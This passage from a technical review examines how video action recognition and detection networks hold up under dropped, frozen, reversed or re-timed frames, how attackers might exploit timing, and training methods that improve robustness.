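Schiappa and colleagues tested six networks on versions of HMDB51, UCF101, Kinetics-400 and Something-Something v2 with 90 perturbations, counting each severity separately. Twenty-five of these change only which frames appear and in what order:

- Changed sampling skips frames at different rates.
- Reversal plays the video backwards, also with skipped frames.
- Jumbling shuffles frames within segments, whose length grows from 4 to 64 frames with severity.
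- Box jumbling keeps each segment intact and shuffles the segments, whose length shrinks from 64 to 4.
- Freezing replaces randomly chosen frames with the frame before, and replaces more of them at higher severities.

The next table converts their absolute scores into accuracy points lost, with Kinetics before the slash and Something-Something after it.

| Change | I3D | SlowFast | X3D | TimeSformer |
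|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sampling | 3 / 25 | 6 / 22 | 4 / 7 | 3 / 1 |
| Reversal | 3 / 48 | 6 / 49 | 4 / 45 | 3 / 30 |
| Jumbling | 3 / 27 | 8 / 26 | 7 / 7 | 4 / 1 |
| Box jumbling | 2 / 14 | 3 / 32 | 3 / 36 | 2 / 15 |
| Freezing | 3 / 35 | 4 / 32 | 4 / 21 | 1 / 14 |

The pixels in the surviving frames were unchanged, but the 3D networks still lost between 7 and 49 points of accuracy on Something-Something. They lost at most 8 points on Kinetics, where averaging over ten clips per video probably helped.

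On Kinetics, each 3D network lost the same number of points on videos with skipped frames whether they played forwards or backwards, so reversal itself added no measurable harm. Xie and colleagues had found the same for I3D. On Something-Something, reversal added 23 to 38 points of loss, partly because some reversed videos show a different class.

TimeSformer lost one point under jumbling, which is hard to explain. At the highest severity, the shuffle mixes frames across 64-frame stretches, which last more than two seconds at 30 frames per second and should badly disturb the order of a short video. Perhaps the shuffle changed the few frames that the network used less than its description suggests, so this score alone is weak evidence that transformers tolerate disorder. TimeSformer also lost less than the 3D networks from reversal and freezing, which is better evidence of an advantage.

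Schiappa and colleagues' scores for HMDB51 do not fully support their claim that the networks are robust to temporal perturbations on every dataset except Something-Something. The table below shows how many points networks pretrained on Kinetics lost and the stride each one uses. R3D is a 3D ResNet, and MViT is another video transformer.

| Network | Stride | HMDB51, changed sampling | HMDB51, freezing | UCF101, changed sampling | UCF101, freezing |
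|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 2 | 24 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| MViT | 4 | 19 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| X3D | 5 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| R3D | 8 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| I3D | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| TimeSformer | 32 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

A loss of 24 points is as large as many of the losses on Something-Something. On HMDB51, the harm from changed sampling also falls steadily as the stride grows, and the pattern on UCF101 is similar. Clips for SlowFast, MViT, R3D and I3D all cover about 64 recorded frames, so clip length does not explain the difference between these networks. Networks trained on closely spaced frames may learn to use the fine motion between them and rely less on appearance than networks trained on widely spaced frames. Results from six networks of different designs can't prove this, but stride fits the scores better than a simple split between 3D networks and transformers does. MViT, a transformer,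 lost more than twice as much as I3D, a 3D network, on HMDB51.

The two benchmarks also gave different results for network size. Yi and colleagues found that larger networks and those that use more computation kept more of their accuracy, while Schiappa and colleagues found no reliable link between size and robustness. X3D has 3.8 million parameters, about a seventh as many as I3D, but it lost 7 points on Something-Something when the sampling changed, compared with 25 for I3D.

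### Why a freeze can hurt less than a changed sampling rate

On HMDB51, five of the six networks lost less accuracy from frozen frames than from changed sampling. A freeze can leave more of the original motion in place, even though it looks worse to a human viewer.

In the Gaussian example, the filter is tuned to an object moving 2 pixels per frame. If one frame freezes, the object stops and then catches up, so the shifts between frames become 2, 2, 0, 4, 2 and 2. A three-frame filter covers two shifts at a time, so the freeze affects it at only three positions, where its response falls from its maximum of 1 to 0.88, 0.76 and 0.88. Taking every second frame makes every shift 4 pixels, and the response falls to 0.76 at every position. Pooling layers that keep the largest nearby value can mask the brief dip from a freeze, but not a drop that lasts for the whole clip.

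A short freeze also leaves the clip's span unchanged. After the freeze, each frame shows what it would have shown without the fault. Changing the skip rate makes the clip cover a different length of time, and the clip may run past the end of a short video.

This advantage disappears when a freeze removes frames that the network needs. All four networks tested on Something-Something lost more from freezing than from changed sampling, and X3D lost three times as much. Schiappa and colleagues spread each network's frames evenly across the video in those tests, so a copied frame can replace the only one that shows a cup leaving the hand. Skipping frames in the file may do less harm under even sampling, because the software still takes frames from the whole video. That may explain why X3D and TimeSformer lost little from changed sampling, but not why I3D lost 25 points.

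Long freezes are also a different matter from short ones, because the clip then comes close to a still picture.

Schiappa and colleagues also collected 4,708 clips of UCF101 actions filmed under unusual conditions, including 251 found by searching for slow-motion or unusually fast videos. A 3D network with a ResNet-50 backbone handled the variation in speed better than MViT did, but handled blocked views and changed scenery worse. These clips show real slow motion rather than repeated frames, but they come from different videos than the original test set, so they may differ in more than speed.

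### Finding when an action happens

Temporal action detection goes beyond recognition because a program must find each action in a long, uncut video and mark when it starts and ends, as well as name it. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Temporal Action Detection Models Against Temporal Corruptions*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested detection models on THUMOS14-C, a damaged version of 213 sports test videos. Actions fill only 29% of the frames, and the videos average more than 15 actions each.

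A prediction counts as correct here if it has the right label and an overlap of at least 0.5 with the true interval. Overlap is the time the two intervals share divided by the total time they cover. If a throw lasts from second 10 to second 14, a correctly labelled prediction of seconds 11 to 15 shares 3 seconds out of 5, an overlap of 0.6, and counts as correct. A correctly labelled prediction of seconds 12 to 16 has an overlap of only 0.33 and counts as wrong. Mean average precision combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of actions found, then averages the result over the classes.

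Zeng and colleagues damaged the middle 1%, 5% or 10% of the frames in each action, using black frames, packet loss, motion blur, overexposure or an object in front of the camera. They also tested one detector, TemporalMaxer, with camera shake, slow motion, time-lapse and a different frame rate. Its precision of 60.72 on clean video shows that this was the version that used I3D features.

| Fault | Mean average precision of TemporalMaxer |
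|---|---|
| None | 60.72 |
| Slow motion | 56.03 |
| Packet loss | 55.95 |
| Camera shake | 50.16 |
| Time-lapse | 45.25 |
| Different frame rate | 40.05 |
| Black frames | 38.83 |

(The values for packet loss and black frames are averages over the three levels.)

Changing the frame rate lowered TemporalMaxer's precision by about a third, much more than the 1.6 points by which frame-rate conversion reduced I3D's accuracy as a recogniser on Mini Kinetics. Detection is probably more sensitive because it needs features from closely spaced moments and can't spread a fixed number of frames over the whole video, as the recognisers did. A wrong frame rate can also make a detector report the wrong times. If it converts frame numbers into seconds at 30 frames per second but the video has 15, it places an action that starts at second 10 at second 5. The short account of the extra tests omits the frame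 rates and how the times were corrected, so the loss may include such timing errors.

Damaged pixels can be just as harmful as timing errors. When Zeng and colleagues damaged a single frame in each action, every detector they tested lost more than one point of precision. The precision of E2E-TAD, which is built on SlowFast, fell from 56.41 to 29.23 when they blacked out the middle 1% of each action. That is about one frame in a four-second action at 30 frames per second. Packet loss at the same level lowered its precision only to 40.32, perhaps because part of the picture survives.

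Most of the added errors were in location. Zeng and colleagues calculated how much the precision of a detector called TriDet would rise if one type of error were removed. Removing boundary errors would add 5.5 points on clean videos and 8.1 on damaged ones, while the gain from removing label errors was nearly the same on both. The analysis covered only the five kinds of damaged frame, so it does not show whether changing the frame rate also harms location more than labelling.

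The damage also depends on where in an action the corrupted frames fall. Zeng and colleagues blacked out five consecutive frames at different points in each action and found the largest losses in the middle. Near the start or end, black frames sometimes raised precision above its value on clean video. They suspect that the detectors treated the black frames as the action's boundary, which was nearly correct in those positions.

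### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks mostly cover other models or other faults. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) includes C3D, I3D, SlowFast and X3D among its 30 classifiers, but it tests deliberate attacks rather than lost frames. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026), which covers programs that match videos to written descriptions, criticises tests in that field because they usually damage each frame separately and ignore the links between frames.

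Like the older results on freezing and skipping, *MATA* (2026) shows that losing frames lowers accuracy. It tests recognition on Diving48, a set of competitive dives that differ mainly in their movements. The program gets one example of each of five dives and must match a new video to one of them. Dropping a moderate number of frames from the new video lowered the accuracy of MATA's own method from 80.1% to 74.2%, while heavy random noise in the pixels lowered it to 63.7%. An earlier method, D²ST, fell from 73.8% to 66.9% with dropped frames and to 55.4% with noise.

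Dropped, frozen and unevenly timed frames also seem to need different protection. *Reliable Egocentric Action Anticipation via Temporal Reliability Suppression and Compositional Graph Decoding* (2026) tests programs that predict a person's next action from head-mounted camera video. The method that performed best on dropped and frozen frames did not perform best on unevenly timed ones.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily four large video models switch to the opposite class when a Something-Something v2 video runs backwards. The two versions of V-JEPA were the most likely to switch. They scored 2.4 times as high on this measure as VideoMAEv2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels, and 9 times as high as VideoPrism, which learns partly by matching videos to text. The robustness formulas count all these switches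 as failures, but the formulas are still fair for freezes and dropped frames, which normally leave the true label unchanged.

Video-language models have shown smaller effects. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) dropped or shuffled frames with a probability of 0.2 in 200 videos. The Gemini 1.5 models lost no accuracy on average, Video-LLaMA3-7B lost 0.8%, and ShareGPT4Video-8B gained 3.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet lost more. With 200 videos, a difference of 3% is about six answers. Such a mild disturbance also gives little indication of how the same models would handle a long freeze.

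## Whether an attacker can exploit timing

An attacker can choose which frames to remove, whereas congested networks and cheap cameras lose frames regardless of what they show. A timing-only attack changes which frames appear and when, without altering the pixels in the remaining frames. Such attacks are largely untested against 3D recognisers, so most of the evidence comes from related systems and from attacks that do change pixels.

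### Who can change the timing

The person who uploads a video has the most control over its timing. Before the platform receives the file, the uploader can delete frames, repeat them or change the speed with an ordinary editor. A camera operator can choose the recording rate, but only for the whole recording, not for selected frames. Someone on the network path can delay or discard packets, but encryption normally hides each packet's contents and a lost packet often damages the pixels of later frames, so this attacker can rarely change the timing alone.

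Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which change to a video raises the network's error most. A black-box attacker can only submit videos and see the labels the network returns. An attacker with neither kind of access has to prepare the attack on a different network, and it may not work on the target.

The effect of a timing attack also depends on how the recogniser picks its frames. Rewriting timestamps has no effect on software that picks frames by count. If the software reads every fifth frame, deleting one frame shifts all later sampling points by one frame, which is a fifth of the normal spacing and probably harmless.

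Viewers may not notice small changes. At 30 frames per second, one missing frame skips a thirtieth of a second, but four in a row skip 0.13 seconds, enough to make a fast-moving arm jump visibly. A 20% change in speed could easily go unnoticed, since people in Wu and colleagues' test typically misjudged playback speed by a factor of 1.64. Doubling the speed of someone walking would be obvious, and the sound would also reveal the change unless the attacker corrected the pitch.

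A fair test must also keep the true label correct for the edited clip. If an attacker cuts the moment when a hand lets go of a cup, a person may not be able to name the action either. The wrong label then reflects missing evidence rather than a weakness of the network.

### Worst-case and random drops

Let X be a clip with the correct label y, and let 𝒟 be the permitted set of drops, such as every way of removing 4 frames out of 32. Write X_D for the clip after someone removes the frames in D and fills the gap by a fixed rule, for instance with the next frames of the video. The worst case is the drop

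$$D^{*} = \arg\max_{D \in \mathcal{D}} L\big(f(X_D),\, y\big)$$

where f is the network and the loss L grows as the probability of the correct label falls. Benchmarks of accidental frame loss pick D at random and report the average result.

The two measures can be far apart. There are

$$\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$$

ways to drop 4 of 32 frames. Suppose that 36 of them lead to a wrong label. A random drop hits one of those about once in a thousand tries, so a benchmark would rate the clip as almost perfectly robust. An attacker who can try every pattern succeeds every time.

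The 35,960 drops are far fewer than the options open to a pixel attack. A clip of 32 colour frames at 224 × 224 pixels contains about 4.8 million numbers. Even if the attacker can only raise or lower each number by one step or leave it unchanged, the count of possible clips has more than two million digits. Many of the drops also produce nearly identical clips, because neighbouring frames look alike.

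The small number of possible drop patterns also helps the defender. At 100 clips per second, a program could test all 35,960 patterns in six minutes, and if none changed the label, the clip would be provably safe against this kind of drop. Pixel changes are too numerous to test this way. The defender loses this advantage with whole videos, because there are about 159 million ways to drop 4 frames from a 250-frame video and roughly 10³⁴ ways to drop 25.

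Averaging predictions over clips gives some protection against an attacker who can remove only a few frames. Suppose a recogniser runs on ten clips, and for each clip it gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and a particular wrong class 0.3. If the attacker raises the wrong class's probability to 1 on one clip, the averages become 0.54 and 0.37, and the label stays correct. The attacker would have to do this to three clips to change the label.

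### Whether harmful speeds amount to an attack

Ganesh and colleagues argue that the 50-point spread in I3D's accuracy on "jump" across speeds shows the network's "vulnerability to targeted temporal attacks". In security research, a targeted attack forces a label the attacker chose in advance, while an untargeted attack only has to produce a wrong one. Ganesh and colleagues measured how often I3D gave the correct label at each speed but did not record which wrong labels it gave, so their results cannot show that an attacker could force a chosen label.

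Changing the speed alone would probably be a poor way to force a particular wrong label. If I3D labels a video correctly at normal speed, the other 14 speeds in the test can produce at most 14 of HMDB51's 50 wrong labels. The actual number is probably much smaller, since I3D is more likely to label a jump at the wrong speed as a similar movement than as "golf". Testing speeds in between would probably add few labels, because neighbouring speeds give nearly the same clip.

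An untargeted attack is more plausible than a targeted one. Some speeds clearly reduce accuracy for some classes, and an attacker who picks a speed for each video must do at least as well as one who uses the same speed for every video. The published figures understate the danger in this respect, because each gives accuracy with all videos at the same speed.

In other respects, the 50-point figure overstates the threat. It is the gap between I3D's best and worst speeds, but an attacker starts from normal speed, which may not have been the best. The test also included speeds so extreme that most viewers would notice them. A fairer estimate would count the correctly labelled videos whose label changes at any speed between, say, 0.8 and 1.2 times normal.

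### Optimised timing attacks

Nobody appears to have published a test that searched for the most harmful frame drops or playback speed and attacked a 3D recogniser with them. An obscure one may exist, but none of the well-known robustness studies includes one. Accuracy under random drops is therefore no guide to how these networks would perform if an attacker chose which frames to drop.

There is no such test, even though methods for searching frame combinations exist. *Search-Map-Search* (2023) describes a search for the combination of frames that gives a recogniser the lowest loss on each training video, whereas an attacker would look for the highest. The search compares short stretches of video before single frames, which saves work because adjacent frames are so similar.

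*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (2026) describes a way to find small sets of frames that support a model's decision on their own. The method removes the least important frames first and stops when the model's confidence has fallen too far. It then sets aside the frames it kept and looks for another such set among those it removed. If a video has five of these sets with no frame in common, an attacker has to remove at least five frames to leave none of the sets intact.

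That gives only a rough idea of how hard an attack would be. The method replaces each removed frame with a neutral one, so the other frames keep their places in time. Actually dropping frames and closing the gap also changes the motion, which could cause an error even when a sufficient subset of frames survives.

Researchers have optimised timing attacks for event cameras. Each pixel in these cameras separately reports the time of each change in its brightness, called an event, so there are no frames. Spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses, often process these recordings. In *Time Is All It Takes*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved some events to other times without adding or deleting any. They had full access to the networks and counted any wrong label as a success.

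On a set of 11 hand gestures, moving 2,000 events, or about 1.2% of a recording, changed the label for 67.9%, 87.2% and 90.9% of the recordings that three networks had each classified correctly. The paper's headline result, over 90% success with fewer than 2% of events moved, therefore holds for one of the three networks. Moving 4,000 events changed the label for more than 98% of these recordings on all three. The input to these networks showed only whether an event had occurred in each time step. When it gave the number of events instead, the attack typically needed up to twice as many moves.

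Choosing events carefully made a large difference in a similar study. Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026) report in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* that optimised retiming succeeded on 99.3% of the recordings in one dataset, compared with 9.7% for a matched control without the optimisation.

So a system can tolerate random timing errors and still fail when someone chooses the errors deliberately. But these attackers had much more freedom than someone who drops video frames. Yu and colleagues' percentages work out to about 160,000 events per gesture recording, and the attacker could move each one to any of ten time steps. Dropping a frame removes all its pixels at once, whereas moving an event changes only one pixel at two moments, which would count as a pixel attack in ordinary video.

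### Predictable sampling

Another comparison of chosen and random damage comes from copy detection, where a program checks whether a video reuses material from a database. In *Counteracting temporal attacks in Video Copy Detection*, Fojcik and Syga (2025) tested Dual-level, which reads one frame from each second of video and won a 2023 competition run by Meta. They measured its micro-average precision, which is 1 if the system ranks every true copy above every false match.

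| Change to the video | Precision of Dual-level |
|---|---|
| None | 0.934 |
| Black frames at random, 1 in 25 | 0.879 |
| Black frames at random, 1 in 10 | 0.867 |
| Middle frame of every second black | 0.371 |
| 1.2 times normal speed | 0.905 |
| 1.5 times normal speed | 0.871 |
| Half speed | 0.928 |

In video at 25 frames per second, blacking out the middle frame of every second reduced precision about ten times as much as blacking out 1 frame in 25 at random, presumably because the program often read those middle frames. Both methods black out about the same number of frames.

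The size of that gap calls for some caution because the paper reports the same precision, to four decimal places, for a different way of selecting frames under the same attack. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. Fojcik and Syga also describe the chosen blackouts as imperceptible, which is doubtful, since a black frame once a second would usually show as a flicker. Blackouts also change pixels, so this isn't a timing-only attack.

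The speed changes come closer to an attack that exploits timing. Fojcik and Syga kept every frame and changed only the playback speed, and precision fell by at most 0.063. The program still took one frame per second, but those frames now came from different moments of the original. Half speed did almost no harm, probably because one frame per second of the slowed video still includes every moment the program would have read at normal speed. They tried only three speeds and did not search for the most harmful one.

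They also built a version that picks frames by content, halfway between the moments of greatest change. Its precision was 0.930 at every speed, and 0.884 when they blacked out the middle of every second. However, they designed those blackouts against a program that reads frames on a fixed schedule. An attacker who knew the new rule would black out different frames, but they did not test this.

Predictable sampling can let an attacker choose the label. *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (Li and Wang, 2020) describes a popular cloud service that processed only the first frame of every second. If someone inserted an unrelated image at each of those points, the service labelled the video from the inserted images alone. An attacker who can change only the timing cannot add images, and can only influence which of the video's own frames are sampled.

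The risk for a 3D recogniser depends on how much of the video it skips. A network that takes 8 frames from a 250-frame video leaves 242 unread, and an attacker who knows how the network picks frames might delete a few so that the important moment falls between the frames it reads. Ten clips of 64 neighbouring frames can cover the whole video.

### A detector that tolerates changes of frame rate

Some video programs hardly react to timing. In *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods*, Ben Hayun, Betser and colleagues (2026) tested a detector meant to separate real videos from AI-generated ones. They took 892 generated videos at 24 frames per second and a matching number of real ones, then kept only every second, third, sixth or twelfth frame. The detector performed essentially the same from 2 to 24 frames per second, even though they had calibrated it at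 8.

The design explains much of this. An image network turns each frame into a list of numbers x_t without reference to its neighbours. The detector then measures the change from one frame to the next and scales it to length 1:

$$u_t = \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{\lVert x_{t+1} - x_t \rVert}$$

A longer gap between frames usually makes the change larger, but the scaling removes its size and keeps only its direction. The detector compares these directions with those in real videos. Half of the final score comes from frames considered individually. A 3D filter has no such scaling step for motion, so this result is little evidence of how C3D or I3D would behave.

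The test is also mild because its frames are evenly spaced. Ben Hayun and colleagues tried harsher changes on 400 real videos. Reversing the frames or shuffling neighbouring ones hardly affected the part of the score that measures motion. Inserting one black or white frame lowered it sharply, because that part of the score depends on the single least natural transition in the video. A detector can therefore be stable under every ordinary change of frame rate and still be sensitive to one well-placed disturbance. Here the disturbance was a foreign frame, which an attacker who controls only timing cannot add.

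### What pixel attacks reveal about time

Researchers have studied pixel attacks on 3D recognisers far more than timing attacks, but some pixel attacks work mainly through changes over time. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2020) made the picture flicker by adding one colour offset to all the pixels in each frame, which added no shape or texture. For I3D's 90-frame clips, the pattern consists of only 270 numbers, three per frame.

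They optimised a single pattern to work on all Kinetics videos and measured its fooling ratio, the share of videos the network had classified correctly but got wrong once the pattern was applied. For comparison, they also tested the pattern with its values shuffled across frames and colours, and a random mix of its highest and lowest values.

| Largest offset, as a share of the pixel range | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
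|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised flicker | 26.2% | 58.4% | 78.1% | 93.0% |
| Same numbers, shuffled | 11.9% | 22.9% | 29.3% | 42.0% |
| Random mix of extremes | 12.2% | 23.6% | 34.2% | 48.0% |

Shuffling cut the fooling ratio by more than half at every strength, so the arrangement of the offsets matters as well as their size. Because the shuffle mixed up colours along with frames, the table doesn't show how much of the effect came from order in time alone. Hwang and colleagues provide separate evidence that order matters. They found that randomising the frame order of an attacked video greatly weakens an ordinary pixel attack.

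Disordered flicker still caused errors in up to 48% of videos, even though flicker contains no information about which action someone is performing. This fits the earlier evidence that networks need expected motion. It also shows that a disturbance can cause this many errors without optimised timing.

The universal pattern had an average offset of 15.5% of the pixel range, and Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see it. When they designed a separate pattern for each video, an average offset of about 1% was enough to fool I3D every time. They had full access to the network in both cases.

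An attacker can also change the pixels in only one frame. That frame has wide influence in a 3D network because each value near the output depends on many input frames. Deleting the frame has a more limited effect because the attacker cannot choose what replaces it, and in a slow-moving video the next frame is almost identical.

Pixel attacks show that 3D recognisers can react strongly to artificial patterns in time. They don't prove that timing attacks work, mainly because a pixel attacker can add those patterns freely, while a timing-only attacker has to create the disturbance from motion already in the video. In a perfectly still shot, the clip is the same whichever frames are dropped, but dropping the same frames from a juggling video could make the balls jump by half the width of the picture.

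### Unknown clip boundaries

An attacker on a live system usually doesn't know where one clip ends and the next begins. If a camera feeds a recogniser that takes 16 frames at a time, a pattern designed to start on the first frame of a clip has a 1 in 16 chance of lining up. To address this, Pony and colleagues trained their flicker pattern from random starting points. The fooling ratio on I3D fell from 93% to 83%, so synchronisation mattered fairly little for that attack.

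Li and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, also attacked classifiers that process a continuous stream. They used a generative network to produce pixel changes that account for the links between frames, and caused misclassification rates above 80% for the activities they wanted to hide. To their surprise, in many scenarios they could apply the same change to every frame, which removes the need to align the changes with particular frames.

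If later frames move up to fill the gap left by a deleted frame, every following clip boundary shifts. Deleting a frame from the first clip may therefore make a deletion pattern planned for the second clip useless. The attacker has to plan deletions across the whole stream or delete frames at regular intervals. Changing the speed avoids this problem because it alters the frame spacing in every clip, wherever the boundaries fall.

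### Transfer between networks

Attackers without access to a recogniser often develop their changes on another one, but these changes can fail on the target. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2021) attributes this partly to networks relying on different temporal patterns, so a change designed around the moments one network uses may miss those used by another. The paper's method optimises the pixel change over several time-shifted copies of the video, and the resulting change works on other networks more often.

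Flicker still transferred between networks. A pattern that Pony and colleagues designed for R(2+1)D fooled R3D on 74.6% of videos, compared with 90.3% for a pattern designed for R3D itself. But R3D's own pattern fooled it on 57.6% of videos even when shuffled. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore be general harm from strong flicker. The two networks also have the same number of layers and take the same 16-frame input, which makes transfer easier.

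Harmful speeds may also differ between networks, since the classes that suffered most in Ganesh and colleagues' test were not the same for each network. An attacker could not count on a speed that harms one network to harm another, but trying all 15 speeds takes only 15 trial videos. The same problem would be a serious obstacle for a pixel attack, because finding a new pattern without the network's weights can take a great many trial videos.

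## How to make recognisers tolerate timing changes

Engineers can correct the frame spacing before the frames reach the network, train the network on many spacings, or build a network that adjusts to the spacing it gets. Correcting the spacing needs no retraining, but it works only if the software has the capture time of each frame.

### Resampling to the training rate

Suppose a network learned from 25-frame-per-second video at a stride of 5, so its input frames were 0.2 seconds apart. To keep that gap, the software can request frames at 0, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds and so on, whatever the recording rate. This is equivalent to changing the stride to

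$$s_{\text{new}} = s_{\text{train}}\,\frac{f_{\text{new}}}{f_{\text{train}}}$$

where f is the number of frames per second. A 60-frame-per-second camera needs a stride of 12, and a 10-frame-per-second camera needs a stride of 2. In both cases, objects shift by the same distance between input frames as in training, and the clip covers the same length of time.

The software also needs the time gap between frames that was used in training. If the training videos had mixed frame rates and the training software selected frames by count, the network was trained on many different gaps, so no single gap can be restored. In that case, the training software has to select frames by timestamp too.

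Resampling cannot recover moments the file does not contain. A 4-frame-per-second camera takes a picture every 0.25 seconds. If the software samples the video every 0.2 seconds, it gets the first frame twice and then frames 0.25 seconds apart. Interpolation can fill gaps with estimated pictures, but if a hand let go of a cup between two frames, those pictures may not show the release.

False timestamps make this method harmful. If someone doubles a video's playback speed by halving the timestamps, software that samples by timestamp gets frames twice as far apart in real time. Dividing the sampling interval by the true speed factor would correct this, but the file normally doesn't record that factor. Estimating it from the pictures is risky because a poor estimate could turn a small mismatch into a large one. The estimator trained by Wu and colleagues was typically off by a factor of 1.91.

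The evidence on how much accuracy resampling restores is indirect. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that networks which sped up their input by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5 did comparatively well on very slow video because the speed-up partly cancelled the slowing. For example, video slowed to 0.2 times normal speed and then sped up by a factor of 2.5 plays at 0.5 times normal speed. But these networks were also trained with the speed-up, so the test doesn't show how much resampling alone helps.

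### Training at many speeds

If the true speed is unknown, the network can learn from videos at many speeds. This is the idea behind T-RECS, the training method of Ganesh and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Take a run of frames from a training video. C3D gets 50 frames, just enough for a 16-frame clip at three times normal speed, and I3D gets 250.
2. Choose a resampling factor α.
3. Fill position i of the clip with frame ⌊αi⌋, the same rule as in the speed tests.
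4. Train the network on this clip with the video's original label.

The next time the same video comes up, α is usually different, so the network learns to give one label to several versions of it. In random resampling, α comes from a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 3.0. In sinusoidal resampling, it depends on v, the number of videos used so far:

$$\alpha = 0.2 + 2.8 \sin(v)$$

As printed, this formula can give values as low as −2.6, which make no sense as speeds. Perhaps the program used the absolute value of the sine, which would keep α between 0.2 and 3.0. About 82% of the training clips would then run faster than normal, compared with 71% under random resampling.

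The table compares both methods with training at normal speed and at four fixed factors. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across 15 test speeds from 0.2 to 3.0.

| Training factor | C3D on HMDB51, accuracy at normal speed | Spread, in points | I3D on UCF101, accuracy at normal speed | Spread, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary training) | 49.41% | 3.11 | 88.95% | 6.00 |
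| 0.4 | 51.76% | 3.36 | 84.69% | 9.29 |
| 0.8 | 51.90% | 3.68 | 88.13% | 6.89 |
| 1.5 | 49.54% | 4.34 | 90.22% | 3.29 |
| 2.5 | 48.10% | 3.21 | 88.82% | 2.65 |
| Random | 49.74% | 1.45 | 91.09% | 2.21 |
| Sinusoidal | 49.54% | 1.26 | 91.83% | 1.92 |

Sinusoidal resampling cut I3D's spread on UCF101 by about two thirds and raised its accuracy at normal speed by almost 3 points. On HMDB51, I3D's accuracy at normal speed rose from 60.92% to 65.42%, and its spread fell from 3.55 to 2.32. C3D became much steadier on HMDB51, but its accuracy rose only from 49.41% to 49.54%, a difference of two videos out of 1,530.

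Some sensitivity to speed remained. A standard deviation of 1.92 across 15 speeds implies a gap of roughly 4 to 10 points between I3D's best and worst speeds. For the class "jump", the gap fell from 50 points to 6.7, or from 15 test videos to two. Ganesh and colleagues don't report the gap for the other classes, so some of those gaps may be larger than 6.7 points.

Training at one other fixed speed often shifted the weakness to different speeds instead of removing it. A network trained at a factor of 0.4 also applied that factor at test time, so test speeds of 0.2 to 3.0 became 0.08 to 1.2. At the slowest speed, I3D's 64-frame clip held only about five different frames. A factor of 2.5 changed the range to 0.5 to 7.5, which helped with slow videos but made the network skip many frames of fast ones. All four fixed factors widened C3D's spread on HMDB51. For I3D on UCF101, the two slow factors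 widened the spread and the two fast ones narrowed it.

The networks with random or sinusoidal training applied no extra factor at test time, so they were tested on the same range of speeds they were trained on. Their advantage over the fixed factors comes partly from this easier test. The test videos also had the same kinds of skipped and repeated frames as the training clips, so the results do not show how well these networks would handle real slow motion or speeds outside that range.

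The method adds no parameters and requires little extra preparation of each training video. It is less useful for networks that already tolerate speed changes. TSN's spread on HMDB51 rose from 0.79 points to 1.47 with random resampling and to 0.94 with sinusoidal resampling, contradicting the paper's claim that stability improved by at least 4.7% in all models. Random resampling also lowered the LSTM model's accuracy on UCF101 by about 2 points.

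### One network for several frame counts

T-RECS uses the same weights and normalisation at every speed, but the Frame Flexible Network of Zhang and colleagues keeps part of the network separate for each sampling rate. During training, it samples a low, a medium and a high number of frames from the same video, for example 4, 8 and 16, and each frame count has its own sub-network.

The sub-networks share their main convolution filters and the final classifier. Each has its own normalisation values and its own small filters that adjust the shared filters' output. These small filters need few parameters because they handle each channel separately. A bypass around them helps preserve what the network learned in earlier training.

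The high-frame sub-network learns from the correct labels, and the other two learn to match its predictions. If p^L, p^M and p^H are the class probabilities from the low, medium and high frame counts, and y is the correct class, training minimises

$$L = -\log p^H_y + \mathrm{KL}(p^H \,\|\, p^M) + \mathrm{KL}(p^H \,\|\, p^L)$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. Sixteen frames usually show more of an action than four, so the 16-frame prediction is a useful guide for the 4-frame sub-network.

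The method also works on a 3D network. The next table shows the accuracy of SlowFast on Something-Something v1 for different numbers of frames in its Fast pathway:

| Frames at test | Trained only on 64 frames | A separate network for each count | Frame Flexible Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.08% | 39.91% | 43.90% |
| 32 | 35.08% | 44.12% | 47.11% |
| 64 | 45.88% | 45.88% | 47.27% |

When tested on 16 frames, the Frame Flexible Network was almost 29 points more accurate than the network trained only on 64 frames. It was also more accurate than a network trained specifically for 16 frames. The gains were smaller on Kinetics, where timing matters less. There, a 2D TSM network trained on 16 frames and tested on 4 scored 64.10%, while its frame-flexible version scored 68.96%.

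Zhang and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing the parts one at a time from the TSM version on Something-Something v1. Without prediction matching, accuracy was 39.61%, 45.65% and 48.07% at 4, 8 and 16 frames, about the same as for separately trained networks. The separate parts and shared filters were therefore enough to remove the mismatch, and matching the 16-frame predictions raised accuracy by another 2 to 3 percentage points. Removing the small adjusting filters lowered accuracy by less than a point at each frame count.

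A simpler alternative is to choose 4 or 16 frames at random for each training step, which resembles random resampling in T-RECS. When both choices were equally likely, TSM reached 37.56% accuracy at 4 frames and 45.37% at 16, the latter about 3 points lower than after ordinary training. Choosing 16 frames more often reduced that loss but removed much of the gain at 4. C3D and I3D had no such loss at normal speed after random resampling, but it is unclear why, because those tests used different networks and datasets from the TSM test.

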